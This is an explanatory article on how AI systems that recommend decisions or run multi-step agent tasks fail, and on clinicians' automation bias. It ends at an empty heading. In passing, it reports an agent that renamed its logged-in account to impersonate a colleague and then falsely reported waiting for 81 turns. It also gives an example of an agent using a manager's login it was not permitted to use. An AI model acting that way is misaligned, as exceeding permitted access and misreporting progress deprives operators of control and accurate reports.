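# How AI systems that recommend decisions or carry out multi-step work fail

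## Systems that answer, systems that recommend and systems that act

Many AI systems now do more than answer questions. Some propose a decision, such as a diagnosis, a ranking of job applicants or the refusal of a loan, and leave a person to adopt it. Others carry out work over a sequence of steps, such as editing files, sending messages, changing records or paying out money. Their mistakes have different consequences from those in a chatbot's reply, largely because people have fewer chances to notice them before they take effect.

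A practical way to sort these systems is by the last point at which a person can catch an error. An *answering system* returns information and leaves the decision and the action to a person, who may notice an error while weighing the answer, deciding or acting. A *recommending system* proposes a decision for a person to adopt. The system has already weighed the options, so the person's last chance to catch an error is when deciding whether to accept the proposal. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out with tools and reading the results. Unless someone has set it up to stop and ask, no one can catch a wrong choice before it takes effect, and people discover the error afterwards from what the agent did.

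Answering, recommending and acting describe how a system is used more than what kind of product it is. The same chatbot can look up a fact, recommend what to do about it and, if it has access to a mailbox, act on its own recommendation. An agent does not necessarily contain a better model than an answering system. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a weak model can be given broad credentials and that a model can reason well without having any authority to act.

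### The four stages of automation

Researchers who studied automation in aviation and process control faced the same sorting problem long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the path from evidence to action into four stages, which later researchers illustrated with a hospital patient:

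1. Gathering information. An alert draws attention to abnormal symptoms.
2. Analysing it. Software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. Selecting an action. Software recommends a treatment on the basis of the diagnosis.
4. Carrying it out. An automated infusion pump delivers the drug.

Designers can automate each stage separately. A hospital might use software for diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the physician, or do the reverse. Designers can also automate a single stage to different degrees. At the third stage, a program might list several options, pick one and proceed unless somebody objects, or decide without asking anyone.

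The *degree of automation* is how much of this path the system takes over. It rises when the system automates a later stage or does more within a stage. In experiments, higher degrees are associated with worse human performance once the automation fails. Systems can be ranked by degree but not measured, and the ranking is incomplete. For example, there is no agreed way to tell whether a system that automates an early stage heavily is more automated than one that automates a late stage lightly.

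Answering systems work in the first two stages, recommending systems reach the third, and agents reach the fourth. The four-stage model places diagnosis in analysis, but a program that proposes a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm is a recommending system for the purpose of catching errors, because the doctor accepts or rejects a finished conclusion. Commonly, an agent prepares an action and a person approves it before it runs, which falls between recommending and acting. Finer scales of autonomy exist, but the distinction between proposing and acting is enough to trace an error's path.

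### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*. The model, usually a large language model, takes in and produces text but cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The harness is the surrounding software, which supplies the model's context, runs its tools and stores its state. A tool is any operation that the harness makes available to the model, such as a database search, a command on a computer or a payment.

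Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, office work. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some facts about the environment, such as the current folder, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular inputs. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

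Zhu and Cai trace this alternation of reasoning, action and observation to ReAct, an early research system. One cycle is a *step*. The whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a *run*, which research papers usually call a trajectory.

Errors can persist because of how an agent's prompt grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the model read or wrote at step 3, including any misreading, is normally still part of its input at step 30. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and the accumulated text may outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, a process called compaction. In an early version, the substitute was a summary written by the model itself. Such a summary can keep a wrong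 conclusion and drop the evidence that would have shown it was wrong.

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it succeeded, because the same model that did the work also writes the message. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed, while the message to the user marks the end of the loop. Zhu and Cai therefore want verification to compare the state of the environment with the goal instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

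They also argue that evaluations should assess the whole system rather than the model alone. They write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing H can change the results even if M stays the same. Their example is SWE-agent, a research system whose designers gave a model purpose-built commands for navigating, editing and testing code, and found that the choice of interface materially affected its performance. A success rate measured in one harness may therefore not carry over to another.

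By late 2026 agents were widely used, though far less than chatbots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September. In October a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), gave a combined figure of more than 40 million users for Codex and ChatGPT for Work, or about one for every thirty of OpenAI's weekly users. Software developers were still the largest group of Codex users in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Other office workers made up about 20 percent and used it mostly to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, though their use of it for research and data analysis was growing fastest. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents at companies with annual revenues above $1 billion reported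 scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than a tenth of Codex users supervise three or more agents at once at some point each week.

### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech, "error" can mean the cause of a breakdown, the breakdown itself or anything in between. Computer engineers use separate terms for these. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

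In an invented example, a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer ordered a coffee machine on 2 March, received it on 20 March and asks for a refund on 10 April, 21 days after delivery and so within the limit. The customer record shows both dates under similar labels, and the AI system mistakes the order date for the delivery date, so it counts 39 days. The fault is the confusing labels and the model's tendency to mix them up. The error is the wrong delivery date in the system's working text. The failure occurs when the shop refuses a refund it owes.

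The error might not have affected the outcome. If the customer had written on 25 March, the system would have counted 23 days from the wrong date and granted the refund, and probably nobody would have noticed. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become visible to users, so a record of good outcomes does not show that a system's internal state was right. They also explain that when one component delivers a wrong result to another, the first component's failure becomes an external fault for the second.

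*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this vocabulary to agents. It specifies a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. An agent completes the task by reaching the goal, but a stricter standard also requires it to use only permitted actions and keep the required conditions intact. An agent that pays the correct refund by using a manager's login completes the task but fails the stricter standard, because it was not permitted to use that login.

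The *first mistake* in a run is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. In the refund case, it is the misreading of the delivery date, because the record had the right date. If a warehouse worker had entered the wrong date and nothing else contradicted it, an agent relying on the record would also wrongly refuse the refund, but without making a mistake at that step, and the repair would have to start in the warehouse.

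### One misread record in three systems

Suppose a clerk asks an answering system when the coffee machine arrived, and it wrongly replies 2 March. The clerk still has to count the days, apply the policy, decide and write to the customer. At any of these steps, the clerk could notice the error by checking the record or reading a remark about a late parcel in the customer's email. If the clerk catches it, there is nothing to undo, because nothing outside the conversation has changed.

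A recommending system instead proposes that the clerk refuse the request because it falls outside the 30-day window. The date appears only as a detail of the reasoning, if at all. To check it before accepting the proposal, the clerk must reopen the record and repeat the work that the software was supposed to save. Reading the proposal more carefully will not help, because its logic is sound given the wrong date. If the clerk rejects the proposal, there is nothing to repair, but accepting it makes the decision in the shop's name, and the shop will later have to reverse that decision and explain itself to the customer.

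Now give the case to an agent, with the goal of resolving the request and permission to read records, change the status of a case and send email. Its run might look like this:

1. It reads the customer record and takes 2 March as the delivery date.
2. It counts 39 days and concludes that the window has closed.
3. It sets the refund request to "refused".
4. It emails the refusal to the customer.
5. It adds a note to the customer's file: claim made outside the return period.
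6. It closes the case and reports that it has resolved the request.

No employee has checked anything, so the first person who can object is the customer, who sees the refusal but may never see the misread date. Zhu and Cai place the customer outside the system, because the customer neither delegated the task nor operated the agent. They call for separate channels through which people in that position can be notified, contest the decision and get a remedy.

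The customer complains on 22 April. A second agent opens the file, finds the note and treats it as settled. It rejects the complaint and marks the account for repeated invalid claims. The first agent's failure has become a fault for the second, which may have made no mistakes given the information it had. The actual return window closed on 19 April, so under the shop's rule a new request would now be too late, even with the date read correctly.

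To fix this, the shop must change the status of the case, pay the refund, correct the note, remove the mark from the account and look for any other decision that relied on the note or the mark. It cannot unsend the emails and can only send a correction. Sending them was an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo by restoring an earlier state.

Some harnesses save checkpoints from which an agent can resume after a problem, but restoring a checkpoint resets only the agent's own state and doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. A restored agent may also repeat actions that have already taken effect, such as payments. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody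 else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Rolling back its memory would have left the account renamed. In their sample of 95 failed runs, which an AI model annotated, restoring the agent's own state to just before the trouble began would have been enough in 35. In another 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

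## How a recommendation can be harmful when its prediction is accurate

In the refund case, a misread date led to the wrong recommendation. A system can also make a harmful recommendation when it has read every record correctly and predicts well. A prediction estimates what will happen, but a good recommendation also depends on what each action would change and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

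Researchers measure the accuracy of such predictions in two main ways. A model has good *calibration* if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that about 20 percent of the cases it scores at 20 percent turn out to have the outcome. It has good *discrimination* if cases with the outcome get higher scores than cases without it. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

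### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a clinic's model gives each patient a probability *p* of having a disease, and the clinic must decide whom to call in for a further test. Testing a healthy patient has a cost, C_FP (for "false positive"). Failing to test a sick one has another, C_FN (for "false negative"). Right decisions count as costing nothing. If the clinic calls the patient in, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the test is needless with probability 1 − *p*. If it does not, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Calling the patient in is therefore cheaper when

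(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a needless test costs $100 and a missed case costs $1,900, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 1,900), or 5 percent.

A perfectly calibrated model might score 1,000 patients on their probability of being sick, giving 700 of them 2 percent, 200 of them 15 percent and 100 of them 60 percent. The three groups would then contain 14, 30 and 60 sick patients, respectively.

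| Whom the clinic tests | Needless tests | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients above 50 percent | 40 | 44 | $87,600 |
| Patients above 5 percent | 210 | 14 | $47,600 |
| Everyone | 896 | 0 | $89,600 |

A 50 percent cut-off is right only when both mistakes do equal harm. Here it does almost as much harm as ignoring the model and testing everyone. If the clinic used the same scores to choose patients for a dangerous operation, and a needless operation did three times as much harm as a missed one, the right cut-off would be 75 percent and nobody in this group should have surgery.

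Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, found that most uses of prediction in decisions about people lack any consensus on how to weigh false positives against false negatives. A threshold that suits one place can also be wrong for another. They describe the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use in deciding whom to detain before trial. In some jurisdictions, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data, so the thresholds don't match the actual risk there and courts detain too many people.

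With a language model, the threshold can be harder to inspect. A model that only advises a customer to buy insurance gives neither a probability nor the costs it assumed. The outcome doesn't settle whether the advice was good, since fire insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which includes an insurance experiment with language models, makes this objection to scoring decisions by their outcomes. The paper also found no credible way to compile an answer key under realistic conditions. It accepts outcomes as a measure only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

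The threshold rule also assumes that acting helps everyone who has the predicted outcome equally. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of two students who are both likely to drop out of school, one because he is struggling with the work and the other because he is about to move to another city. Tutoring may keep the first in school but will do little for the second. The model can predict both outcomes correctly without showing whom to tutor.

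### Predicting a stand-in for what matters

The outcome that matters is often hard to measure, so developers train a model to predict a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for that outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed how much the choice of proxy can matter. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

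The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a more accurate forecast of costs would have reproduced the gap in illness. The researchers suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may explain the lower costs.

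To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the group with the highest predicted risk when the model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

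The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Past treatment hidden in the data

Even when a system is built to predict the right outcome, such as death, its data come from patients who received treatment. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

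The model correctly predicted that asthmatics with pneumonia were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their risk was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but the hospital using the model needed to know their risk if it sent them home. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had received intensive care too.

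The researchers noticed the pattern because this system expressed what it had learned as readable rules. The project's neural networks had almost certainly learned it too. Although they were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model on one dataset, the researchers never used them on patients. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

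Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each factor on a separate graph, and applied it to 14,199 of the project's patients. It was slightly more accurate than the simpler model. It learned the asthma pattern again, but an expert could see the pattern and delete it. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Experts will only delete a pattern that looks odd to them, so one that came from past treatment but looked medically plausible could easily stay in the model.

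### Outcomes that nobody observed

Some decisions determine whether anyone ever observes an outcome to learn from. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees how well people work only if it hires them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes such cases as having *selective labels*.

In an invented example, 100 people with low incomes apply for loans. Loan officers interview them all and lend to the 20 who make the best impression, and 18 repay. The records show that 90 percent of low-income borrowers repaid, but they don't include what the officers learned in the interviews. A model trained on these records might recommend lending to all 100. The repayment rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the other 80 would have repaid, to 98 percent, if all of them would have, and more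 records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to similar cases they did observe. According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, this often fails when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded (selective labels), even if the data contain everything the experts knew. If lenders have always refused a certain kind of applicant, there are no similar borrowers to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing outcomes, but a model that treats consistent refusals as correct cannot show that the experts were wrong.

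*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the harder case where the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data. For some error measures, it can still give a range for how well an algorithm would perform. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the data account for why some outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome observed.

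Selective labels also hide some mistakes more than others. A lender that wrongly grants a loan finds out when the borrower defaults, but one that wrongly refuses a loan never learns that the applicant would have repaid. A model that recommends too many refusals can therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A recommendation can also affect the outcome that the model predicted. If a lender charges a higher interest rate because it expects a customer to default, the larger payments make default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead prevent the jam it predicts, because drivers avoid that road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that customers may also change their finances to get a better credit score. Long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern worried that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the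 activity it was forecasting, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023).

Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in 2020. *Performative prediction* is prediction that influences the outcome it is about. Developers ordinarily choose a model that makes the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains the alternative measure that Perdomo and colleagues introduced, *performative risk*, which can be written as

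PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the model's settings, ℓ is its error on a case *z*, and E is the average. D(θ) is the population of cases that arises once people use the model, so changing the model also changes the data used to test it.

Predictions have low performative risk when they fit the outcomes they help to bring about, but those outcomes can still be bad. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that developers can always find predictions that meet strict standards of calibration on the outcomes those predictions bring about. It also constructs cases in which such predictions are perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variation in outcomes, which makes them useless for telling people apart.

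Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* how an accurate model can harm patients while appearing to improve. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

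To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-growing tumours, and 60 of those patients survive six months with or without it. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The model gives only two different scores, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who got the higher score and the share of non-survivors who got the lower one.

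- Before the change, 100 patients survive, 60 of them with slow-growing tumours, and 100 die, 60 of them with fast-growing tumours. The AUC is (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60.
- After it, 80 survive, 60 of them with slow-growing tumours, and 120 die, 80 of them with fast-growing tumours. The AUC is (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 ≈ 0.71.

Twenty more patients have died, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a *harmful self-fulfilling prophecy*. Conversely, if a hospital starts treating high-risk patients it used to leave untreated, and the treatment works, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

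What a change in AUC means therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

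These results hold for a simple setting with two groups of patients in fixed proportions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues support them with proofs and simulations, not patient data, so the results show that the problem can arise but not how often.

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only where treatment made no difference. But a hospital could easily take the lost calibration as a sign that the model is out of date. If it retrained the model on the new records, the model would correctly predict 20 percent survival without radiotherapy, and the hospital would have even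 more reason to withhold it.

Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right, even when the outcome doesn't change. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who is predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was correct, but the death looks the same in the records as one that treatment would have prevented.

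### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a whole class of systems has these faults. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing decisions about that person on the prediction. They compiled 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including systems for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They raised seven objections, including proxy targets, unrepresentative data and the gap between prediction and intervention, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems.

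Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also object that many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS, a tool for assessing criminal defendants, uses 137 pieces of information, yet a simple model using only two performed nearly as well. None of the eight systems seemed to offer people an adequate way to contest a decision, and providing one would take much of the labour that automation was supposed to save. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular one is not harmful. They are more lenient when the stakes are low, as when a travel agency chooses whom to send advertisements.

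The evidence behind this conclusion is uneven. For one life-insurance system, the evidence for all seven objections is only partial or circumstantial, which the critics attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. One of their examples of failure, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is also ambiguous. Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study of hospital patients found 0.63. The tool may have worked badly. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that an AUC can also fall because doctors act on the warnings and save patients, so the lower figure alone does not show that the tool did harm.

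Defenders of prediction reply that human decisions have many of the same faults. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. A loan officer never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a doctor who withholds treatment from a patient expected to die will usually see the prediction come true. Doctors also did little to correct the health-cost algorithm, although they had the final say over most enrolments. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

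Obermeyer and colleagues consider bias from a badly chosen target fixable, and their 84 percent reduction is good evidence for that. It does not settle the wider dispute, because a better measure of need does not test the health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. Estimating who benefits requires experiments or further assumptions about cause and effect. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that this extra work removes much of the appeal of predictive optimisation, which was supposed to produce good decisions from data that organisations already had.

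A fair test would compare decisions made with the system to those people make without it, including their mistakes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives a random group of doctors or other caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without access. This measures the combined effect of the model's advice and the caregivers' response to it. Sound advice will show no benefit if caregivers ignore it, and harmful advice will do less damage if they recognise and reject it.

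## Why people accept wrong recommendations, and what reduces it

People who work with a recommending system often accept its bad advice, including advice they would have rejected if they had judged the case alone. *Automation bias* means accepting an automated output instead of checking it oneself, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a clerk refuses a valid refund because the software recommended refusing it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour in an image that the software scored as low risk.

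Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, are easier to count because researchers can ask people to judge a case alone, show them the system's advice, and see how often wrong advice turns a right judgement into a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI system's estimates in view. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7 percent of the time, in line with the 6 to 11 percent that earlier studies found in other medical fields.

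*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, reports that clinicians in one study accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10 percent of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

### Why people defer

Checking takes effort, and a recommendation lets people skip it. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to process all the evidence they have. Designers cannot remove this temptation entirely, because organisations usually buy these systems to save effort.

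A heavy workload makes people more tempted to accept a recommendation without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias to the need to divide limited attention and found it strongest when people had a lot to deal with. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. In the pathology experiment, wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often under a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one experiment in which time pressure increased people's reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

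Even people who do their own checking may not start from a neutral position. *Anchoring* is giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers measure how far advice moves a numerical judgement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. People typically move about 0.3 of the way towards advice, but family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 0.54 of the way. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Moving towards advice can improve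 an answer, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, but it does harm when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

A record of reliability also encourages people to defer. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and some of the later ones were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was 79.7 percent when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed. But the mechanism is plausible, because people who check a reliable system rarely find errors and have little reason to keep checking. People who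 must approve an agent's actions one after another face the same problem, known as approval fatigue.

Shared responsibility may also make people check less. A doctor may assume that the manufacturer tested the software and the hospital vetted it, while both rely on the doctor to catch its mistakes. Sánchez notes that accountability for such software's advice is spread across its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users. This cause is hard to distinguish from people saving effort, because both result in less checking.

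More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence in an assisted decision is a poor sign that the person checked it.

### Rejecting good advice

People also give too little weight to correct recommendations. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam diagnosed chest X-rays with help from an AI model. The model was more accurate than most of them, but they sometimes discounted its advice when it disagreed with their own conclusions, and on the whole they did no better with it than without.

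A 2024 trial with a language model, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, had a similar result. Researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to the model scored a median of 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with access may have rejected good advice, but others may never have received it, since they had to decide what to ask and many had little practice with such models.

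Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often the same people rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of CORA, a system built on a language model that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept the right answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. So they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at about the same rate, roughly one time in three.

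### How good the advice has to be

Whether advice helps depends on how often it is right and on what people do with it. Let *p* be how often the advice is right. Let *a* be how often the person ends up right when the advice is right, and *b* how often the person ends up right when it is wrong. Then

team accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose a person who is right 80 percent of the time working alone starts using a system that is right 90 percent of the time. The person then decides correctly in 95 percent of the cases where the system's advice is right and 40 percent of the cases where it is wrong. The person's accuracy with the system is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, up from 0.80.

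If the system gets worse and people keep treating its advice the same way, team accuracy is 0.40 + 0.55 × *p*, which falls below 0.80 once *p* drops under about 0.73. The person would then do better without the system, even though it is still right nearly three times out of four. In practice, *a* and *b* may change, because people who notice more mistakes will probably become more suspicious. But a hospital that starts treating a new kind of patient may not notice for some time that its software has become less accurate.

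The team in this example also does slightly worse than the system alone. In 100 cases, the person corrects 4 of the system's 10 mistakes but makes a wrong decision in 4.5 of the 90 cases where the advice was right. With the same *a*, the team would beat the system only if *b* exceeded 0.45.

The dermatology study's published counts give real values for the formula. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, so *p* was 0.875. Physicians' final decisions were right in 577 of those 644 cases, so *a* was about 0.90, and in 31 of the other 92, so *b* was about 0.34. Overall, the physicians were right 82.6 percent of the time, up from 70.8 percent before they saw CORA's answers but below CORA's 87.5 percent.

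Wrong advice explains only part of the gap between 34 percent and the physicians' usual 70.8 percent. Before they saw any advice, the physicians were right in only 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, or 52 percent. Some questions were hard for both the physicians and CORA. Wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by 17, and right advice increased it by a net 104. A hospital deciding whether to use such a system would also need to know how serious the mistakes were, since 17 missed melanomas could outweigh 104 better choices of skin cream.

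### Trials with planted errors

Because good systems are seldom wrong, researchers often plant errors in the advice to see whether people notice. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

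Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70 percent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), according to the preprint. Physicians given the flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. These averages cover all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the drop in the cases with errors was about twice as large as these averages show.

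Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. A plausible but mistaken note from a colleague may also mislead a doctor. To test this, researchers would need a control group that receives the same flawed text attributed to a human expert. If those doctors did just as badly, the trial would have measured how people respond to misinformation in general. If they did better, the difference would be due to the other group's belief that the advice came from a machine.

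The trial also lacked a group that received no recommendations, so part of the 14-point gap may come from the help that unaltered advice gave the higher-scoring physicians. The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. It still matters for patient safety that doctors with 20 hours of training missed errors they were qualified to catch. Whether the objection is right mainly affects the remedy. If doctors trust any confident text equally, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will not be enough.

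### Physicians who kept trusting a useless classifier

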